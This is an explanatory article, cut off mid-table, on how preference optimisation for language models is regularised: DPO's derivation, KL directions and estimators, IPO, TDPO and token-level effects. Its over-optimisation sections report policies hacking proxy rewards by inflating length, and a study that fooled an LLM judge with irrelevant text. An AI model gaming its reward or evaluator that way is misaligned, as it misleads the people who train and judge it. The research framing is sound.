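# Regularising preference optimisation for language models: token-level KL constraints, latent-space alternatives and over-optimisation

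## What is preference optimisation, and why does it need a regulariser?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People, or another model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones. Most chat assistants go through some version of this after they have learned to predict text. Nearly every method adds a regulariser, a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, because without one, training can produce answers that score well but are no better. The usual regulariser acts on the probabilities of the words the model produces, while newer ones act on its internal activations. It is not yet known whether the newer ones work better.

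### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible answers y to a prompt x, which researchers call the policy.

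A model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. Preference training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of that model usually becomes the reference model, π_ref.

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Hence the preference pair: one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To learn from such pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that

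P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The assumption is a strong one, since a single score per answer leaves no room for circular preferences, and it treats two groups of people who want different things as noise.

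### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Minimising this loss maximises the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Then the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

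Direct alignment methods do not train a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best known of them, DPO. It showed that the policy's probabilities, compared with the reference model's, can stand in for the reward. The policy can therefore be trained with a classification loss on the preference pairs, without generating answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) grouped DPO with two other methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-probability ratios.

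Both routes start from the same objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is the regulariser, which penalises the policy's distance from the reference model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. If β is very large, the policy stays where it started, and if β = 0, training maximises only the reward. With PPO, developers usually subtract β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability from each answer's score.

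### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under P. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. With the policy first, as in the objective above, it is the reverse KL. With the reference model first, it is the forward KL. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B:

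| Reference model (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | infinite | 0.69 |

In the top two rows, the policy almost stops producing B, an answer that the reference model produced half the time. Reverse KL stays small, never exceeding 0.69, because it averages over the policy's own answers and B is rarely among them. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of B approaches zero. In the bottom two rows, the policy starts producing an answer that the reference model almost never produced, and the two divergences swap behaviour. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, describes the top-row contrast in general form and uses the common names "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse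 KL.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL while training a small Qwen3 model on mathematical reasoning and got better results with reverse KL. This may be because forward KL keeps the output more random than mathematics needs, but the comparison did not test that explanation separately.

### What the constraint is for

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers diverse.

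In the standard pipeline, the reward model learns from pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model wrote, so its scores for answers unlike those are extrapolations. Reverse KL is suited to limiting reliance on these scores because it penalises answers that are improbable under the reference model. It is still an indirect safeguard, because the reward model can also give a wrong score to an answer that is quite probable under the reference model.

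The constraint also seems to protect ordinary fluency. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On a dialogue dataset, the model trained with the KL term beat the fine-tuned starting model in 64% of comparisons. Without the KL term, the answers were even longer and the win rate was 51%. The gap was much smaller on two question-answering datasets (56% with the KL term against 53% without, and 59% against 58%). The researchers suggest that repetitive filler diverges strongly from the starting model, so the KL term steers the policy towards longer answers with actual content. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not isolate the effect.

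The regulariser gives only a weak guarantee of diversity. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Every answer the reference model could give therefore remains possible, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in a related setting, but its probability can become tiny. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one has a reward one point higher, the odds in its favour under the optimal policy are 73 to 27 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related narrowing in training on problems with checkable solutions, where probability concentrates on answers the reference model already favoured and rarer lines of reasoning fade. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes mode collapse, the shrinking of the output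 to a few answers, to KL penalties that are too strong. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a larger β brings the policy closer to the reference model and all its variety.

### Over-optimisation, and the case of length

The reward used in training is an estimate of what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the gap between the two measurable by separating a proxy reward, the imperfect score that training optimises, from a gold reward, a better score used only to judge the result. Over-optimisation occurs when further training on the objective lowers true quality. In the paper's experiments, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting errors in the proxy, causes many such cases.

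Answer length is the best-documented example. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. The chosen answers in that data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, the policy's answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of training, which lasted two full passes.

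The same experiments suggest how a four-token length bias in the data can lead a policy to double the length of its answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability works as an implicit reward. On answers from the dataset, this implicit reward had little or no relation to length. On new answers written by the trained policies, length explained 30 to 46% of its variance. This is consistent with the accuracy argument for the KL term, that a reward learned from preference data is less accurate on answers unlike that data.

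Reinforcement learning has the same problem. When Singhal and colleagues used an ordinary learned reward on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The share was 27% on the dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions, so length explained less of the gain there. A longer answer isn't always worse, because it may contain more information, but length that keeps growing after quality has stopped improving is a sign of a problem.

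### How researchers judge quality

All of this depends on some measure of true quality, and each measure in common use has a known fault.

Gold reward models are the cheapest to use at scale. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model can give any answer a precise score at no labelling cost. But the scores treated as truth are a model's output, so a policy that exploits the gold model's mistakes would count as improved. The labels were also more consistent than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred.

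Most work on direct alignment uses a language model as judge instead of a gold reward, and for years the judge was usually GPT-4. The judge compares an answer from the policy with one from a baseline and picks the better. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and Rafailov and colleagues used this measure in their 2024 experiments. The main weakness is that judges respond to features other than quality, and GPT-4 was notorious for favouring longer answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers. They acknowledge that the early peak in win rate in their own results may be partly due to the judge's bias towards long answers.

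Judges have changed since then. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models of the 2024–25 generation on pairs of answers with the same content. Three preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five chose the version in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) in 73 to 97% of a sample of pairs, against 57% for two human annotators. With a plain prompt, the five judges matched human verdicts, ties included, in 58 to 66% of cases, and the best prompting strategy reached 71%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) included five judges from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These newer judges hardly reacted to the order of the answers and marked padding down, but an emotional tone or an invented citation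 still changed their verdicts. Win rates from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not on the same scale, and much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from the years when judges rewarded length.

The AlpacaEval benchmark turned this kind of judging into a public leaderboard. Its second version has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily change the score. The baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

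Their remedy is the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Then they set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. This narrowed the range of the baseline's win rate to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models in common the gain is just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

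The correction adjusts only for length, and even that adjustment is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it asked for. The judge itself is a much larger weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by submitting the same irrelevant text in answer to every instruction. That text was designed to fool the judge, and ordinary preference training may never produce anything close to it, but no length correction would have caught it.

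## How does DPO turn a limit on whole answers into a limit on tokens?

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO-style training, in which both the reward and the KL penalty apply to whole answers. Algebra turns this objective into a loss on preference pairs that uses only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The limit on whole answers becomes a limit on a sum over tokens. The KL term itself disappears in this derivation, which is why researchers disagree about how strongly DPO constrains the model.

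### From the objective to the loss

The derivation begins by finding the policy that maximises the objective for a given reward. Divided by β, the objective for a prompt x is

Σ π(y | x) log [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The values of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not sum to one, so they are not probabilities yet. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

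π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then simplifies to log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_opt). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so only π_opt maximises the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, spells out this proof.

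Take a prompt with three possible answers (KL is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Halving β adds 0.41 to the average reward and nearly triples the KL divergence. Answer B's reward is above the reference model's average, but the answer loses a little probability even at β = 1 because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.03 in that column.

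For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example at β = 1, the three log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding 1.03 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of a preference in which every term is a log probability from one of the two models.

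The last step puts the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum and fits it to the data. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let

h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh). At the start the policy equals the reference model, so h = 0 and the loss is log 2. Each update raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−βh), so pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly count most. σ(−βh) falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 at βh = 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

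The equivalence with reinforcement learning can hold even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever a best-fitting reward function exists for the preferences, but typical preference data can violate this condition.

### What a sum over tokens hides

A model's probability for an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Write s_t for the prompt plus the tokens before position t, and y_t for the token at that position. Then

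log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)].

The KL divergence splits up in the same way. It is the average of this log ratio over answers that the policy writes. If one averages each term over the token at its own position first, with the earlier text held fixed, each term becomes a token-level KL:

KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) = E [Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t))].

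This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The outer average is over answers sampled from the policy, so summing token-level KLs along answers from another source gives a different quantity. A KL limit on whole answers applies to the sum over tokens. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer reaches 5 nats, and the objective doesn't specify how the policy must distribute that total across tokens.

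Suppose training makes each of the 100 tokens in an answer about 5% more probable, adding 0.05 nats to each log probability. The log ratio for the whole answer is then 5. It is also 5 if 99 tokens keep their probabilities and one becomes 148 times as probable, rising from 0.5% to 74%. At β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.5 in both cases, so DPO does not distinguish a slight change of style throughout the answer from a near reversal of the policy's choice at a single token.

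Token-level KLs distinguish the two cases better. If the 100 tokens each started at a probability of 50%, their KLs add up to 0.13 nats, while the single large shift has a KL of about 3.4 nats (assuming the probabilities of the other tokens at that position shrink in proportion). But the sum still treats a KL of 3.4 at one position the same as a KL of 0.034 at each of 100 positions.

### The log ratios as token values

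Does the share of each token in the sum mean anything? Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it does. They describe writing as a series of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action leads to exactly one new state, the same text with the token added. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for such problems, the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward still to come, net of KL penalties, if the model adds token a to text s and acts optimally afterwards. V(s) is the corresponding value before the model picks a token. Under the KL-regularised objective the best policy is

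π_opt(a | s) = exp [(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β].

A language model already has this form. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. One can therefore read the logits, multiplied by β, as Q-values for some reward. Combining this formula with the rule that links the value of one state to the next gives

β log [π_opt(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

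If the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, the log ratio for every earlier token measures how much that token raised or lowered the value of the answer so far. Adding up the terms cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which both answers share. The result is exactly the DPO loss, with an interpretation for each token.

The evidence for this reading is suggestive but thin, because it is a qualitative result from selected examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token log ratios changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else, although the training labels had covered only whole summaries.

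They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. This should find better answers if log probabilities act as values. With five beams, the win rate on 256 held-out prompts rose by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers take as a sign of over-optimisation.

The theory describes a policy that has reached the optimum. In training, the loss depends only on the total for each answer, so a policy that credits the wrong tokens can get the same loss on a given pair. Only patterns across many pairs can favour the right split. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) instead learns the token values explicitly, using reinforcement learning. It performed about as well as PPO on the KL-regularised objective, and language-model judges often preferred its answers.

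### A constraint without a KL term

DPO's loss is derived from a KL-regularised objective, but training never computes a KL divergence. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) calls DPO implicitly KL-regularised with strength β, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) locates the constraint in the use of the reference model. In *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) list DPO's constraint as zero in their comparison of loss functions and rate its control as weak. The zero describes only the loss being minimised, so it does not contradict the other descriptions mathematically.

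Yin and colleagues rearrange the margin βh to make this plain:

β [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − β [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair, and the loss depends on the reference model only through this number. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 3 nats higher than the chosen answer, the margin is zero when the policy has the same 3-nat gap and positive when the policy's gap is smaller.

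This leaves two large gaps, the first of which concerns answers outside the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability and the data compare only the first two. Policies with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both have a 3:1 ratio between the first two answers, so their DPO loss is the same. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.15 and 0.91, so an explicit KL term would distinguish them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has the same indeterminacy when the data leave out an answer.

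The other gap concerns answers in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from its reference value. For example, if both log ratios fall by 10 nats, h stays the same.

Still, the implicit constraint can work well in practice. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier as the true reward. They varied the strength of the constraint and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. A KL penalty in the loss is therefore not always necessary for an efficient trade-off between reward and KL. But the model was small, the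 task was narrow, and the preference labels came from the same classifier as the reward, so the result is only weak evidence about harder tasks with noisy labels.

### When preferences look certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If raters always prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The formula for the optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

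The loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as the gap h grows, so training on a pair with a consistent label always pushes the gap wider. β affects only how far the policy has to move to reach a given confidence in the label. For 99% confidence, h must reach 4.6 at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.1.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, the correct reward difference is finite, at 1.39. But three raters will all choose A about half the time, and with a single label per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%.

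RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because reward models underfit. They give finite scores where an exact fit to the data would require infinite ones, and the KL term can counterbalance a finite score. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

They trace the problem to the scale on which the objective counts preferences. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log odds of being preferred, log [p/(1 − p)], which has no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 on this scale, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability p itself, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for a pair becomes

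(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO gives the gap h a target, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 (the paper writes τ for β), and the loss rises again if h overshoots it. If two answers, A and B, are equally likely under the reference model and A is always preferred, DPO drives the probability of A to 1 for any β. IPO stops at 0.62 for β = 1 and at 0.99 for β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the model moves from the reference.

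The difference appears only as the gap grows. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses losses of this family by expanding them around h = 0. For DPO, the expansion begins log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8. The squared term acts as a regulariser, and if the loss ended there, h would settle at 2/β. The remaining terms remove this limit. *Generalized Preference Optimization* also shows that a squared penalty on dataset answers cannot replace a KL penalty, because reducing it step by step may not reduce the KL divergence.

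IPO's argument is correct about where the loss has its minimum, but it does not show how close ordinary training gets to it. Developers stop after a few passes through the data, and a language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so training cannot adjust each gap independently. The paper's tests used toy problems with at most four options.

### The explicit penalty and its estimators

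PPO-style training applies the KL penalty directly. The policy generates an answer, and each token incurs a penalty of β times its log ratio. The reward model's score is added at the last token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), names a KL penalty on generated samples as the most popular regulariser in RLHF. Because the policy generates the samples itself, the penalty applies to whichever answers it favours. A policy that put 96% of its probability on an answer missing from the data would incur the penalty in almost every sample.

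The price is that training has to estimate the KL divergence from a limited number of samples. Three estimators are in common use. With ρ for the policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the reference model's, they are

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, OpenAI's InstructGPT estimated KL divergence with k1, and DeepSeekMath used k3. Both estimators equal the true KL divergence on average, but k3 was attractive because it is never negative and is usually less noisy.

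An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still train the policy wrongly. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The policy affects the KL divergence both through the probabilities in the formula and through which tokens get sampled. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it accounts only for the probabilities, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the sampling.

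A small case shows how much this matters. The reference model gives tokens A and B 50% each, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The gradients are with respect to the logit of A, and a positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference model:

| | Value if A sampled | Value if B sampled | Average | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.22 |
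| k2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Exact KL | | | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the loss, k1 has a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without regularising the policy. k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong. k3 gives 0.30, which is the gradient of the forward KL. In the reward, k1 is correct because its negative value for B acts as a bonus for a token to which the policy gives less probability than the reference model does. k3 penalises B the most, so in this example it pushes the policy further from the reference model.

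An early token in an answer affects every later token-level KL, because each KL depends on the text before it. A loss that treats each position separately omits this effect. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for it, because reinforcement learning passes later penalties back to earlier choices.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and putting k1 in the loss was often unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward scored higher. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. For the Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These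 two set-ups differ both in the direction of the KL and in whether the gradient covers later tokens, so the comparison does not show which difference causes the gain. A program checked the answers for correctness, so the experiments provide little evidence about over-optimising a learned reward. Smaller values of β gave better results.

How far the policy moves seems to matter too. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave similar reward for a given KL to using the correct gradient. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress.

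GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, usually uses k3 in the loss. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the KL term wrong, and recommends k1 in the reward until the libraries adopt a corrected k3.

All three estimators use only the probabilities of the token that the policy sampled at each position, even though both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses the full set of probabilities to calculate the exact token-level KL at each position of a sampled answer. This removes part of the noise but requires processing the whole vocabulary at every step.

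## What changes when each token gets its own constraint?

DPO limits only a sum over the tokens of an answer, so a few tokens could account for much of the change. Experiments show that this happens, and more so as β shrinks. Several newer methods therefore give each position its own constraint or weight. They improve some measures of quality and diversity, but almost no experiments have tested whether they reduce over-optimisation.

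### A few tokens change far more than the rest

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, with DPO at five values of β. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with answers that GPT-4 had scored. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

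| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 that earlier work on these models had used. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001. Lowering β below the best value kept improving the policy's ranking accuracy on the preference data, but the quality of its answers fell quickly.

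Liu and colleagues compared each token's average log probability under the trained Mistral model and the reference model, using held-out answers, to see how a small β affects individual tokens. A small share of the vocabulary changed much more than the rest, and this share grew as β shrank. They point to average differences of −10, which make a token about 22,000 times less probable. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found the same pattern within single answers from a newer Llama model. Most token log ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically near −10.

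Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the answer, lost the most probability on average. It lost more at smaller β, and the answers generally became longer. Halving the probability of stopping at each paragraph break from 50% to 25%, for example, would double the average answer from two paragraphs to four. With the best β, Mistral's average answer grew from 205 to 359 tokens.

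The reference model still limits these changes to some extent. When Liu and colleagues removed it and used β log π(y | x) as the implicit reward, the best win rate was 12.8% and the average answer reached 745 tokens. They conclude that a KL constraint on whole answers does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens, and they suggest that these changes make the model unstable. Both the extreme changes and the degenerate text appear at small β, which is consistent with that suggestion, but no experiment kept those tokens from changing to see whether quality recovered.

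### TDPO puts a KL term at every position

In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on film reviews and measured the sequential KL, the sum of the token-level KLs along an answer from the dataset. Under DPO, it grew faster on rejected answers than on chosen ones. This observation motivated their method, TDPO, which includes the sequential KL in the loss.

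The derivation begins with an objective for a single position. For a partial text s from the dataset and a candidate next token z, it is

maximise E[A_ref(s, z)] − β · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)),

where the average is over tokens z drawn from the policy. A_ref(s, z) is the advantage of z: the expected final reward after adding z, written Q_ref(s, z), minus the expected reward before choosing a token, V_ref(s). Both expectations assume that the reference model writes the rest of the answer.

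This is the problem from which DPO started, with tokens in place of whole answers, so the solution has the same form:

π_opt(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) exp(Q_ref(s, z)/β) / Z(s).

Solving for Q_ref gives β log [π_opt(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)] + β log Z(s). In DPO the Z terms cancelled because both answers had the same prompt. Here Z depends on the text so far, which differs between the two answers as soon as they diverge. TDPO gets rid of it one position at a time. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, z) over the reference model's own next tokens, and it contains the same β log Z(s). Subtracting it leaves

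A_ref(s, z) = β log [π_opt(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)] + β · KL(π_ref(· | s) ‖ π_opt(· | s)).

The objective contained a reverse KL, but the result contains a forward KL because the average log ratio under the reference model is exactly minus the forward KL. In the earlier example, the reference model gives two tokens 50% each. If the best policy gives them 80% and 20%, the log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22 under the reference model. At β = 1, adding the forward KL of 0.22 to each log ratio gives advantages of 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero, as advantages must.

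Let D(y) be the sum of the forward KLs along an answer y, with the policy in training in place of π_opt. Adding up the advantages along each answer and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the first version of the loss:

TDPO₁: −log σ(βh − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)]).

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also split the reward over tokens, but their derivation gave plain DPO. They measured token values under the best policy. Zeng and colleagues measured them under the reference model instead, which produces the extra term.

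The extra term has an awkward side effect. The loss falls when D(y_w) rises, so training pushes the policy away from the reference model along the chosen answers. The second version removes that push:

TDPO₂: −log σ(βh − α[βD(y_l) − sg(βD(y_w))]).

The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the current value of βD(y_w) but treats it as a constant when computing the update. The KL term's only direct effect is now to hold the policy close to the reference model along the rejected answers. D(y_w) still affects each pair's weight, which increases the further D(y_l) exceeds D(y_w). The coefficient α sets the strength of the whole term, and α = 0 gives DPO. Neither α nor the stop-gradient follows from the derivation. Zeng and colleagues added the stop-gradient because they preferred stable training to fast training, and α to tune the balance between alignment and diversity.

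Forward KL is well suited to limiting some of the extreme changes that DPO causes. If the reference model gives a 50% probability to ending the answer at a given position, and training lowers that log probability by 10, the forward KL there is 4.7, while the reverse KL is only 0.7. But if the probability started at 0.1%, the same fall adds only about 0.01 to the forward KL. TDPO therefore gives little protection against large relative drops in the probability of tokens that were already rare.

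### What TDPO improved

Zeng and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data with four methods, including a version of DPO derived from forward instead of reverse KL. They measured accuracy against the chosen answers in the test set. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 answers per prompt and computed their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
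|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| DPO with forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.1% | 4.73 |
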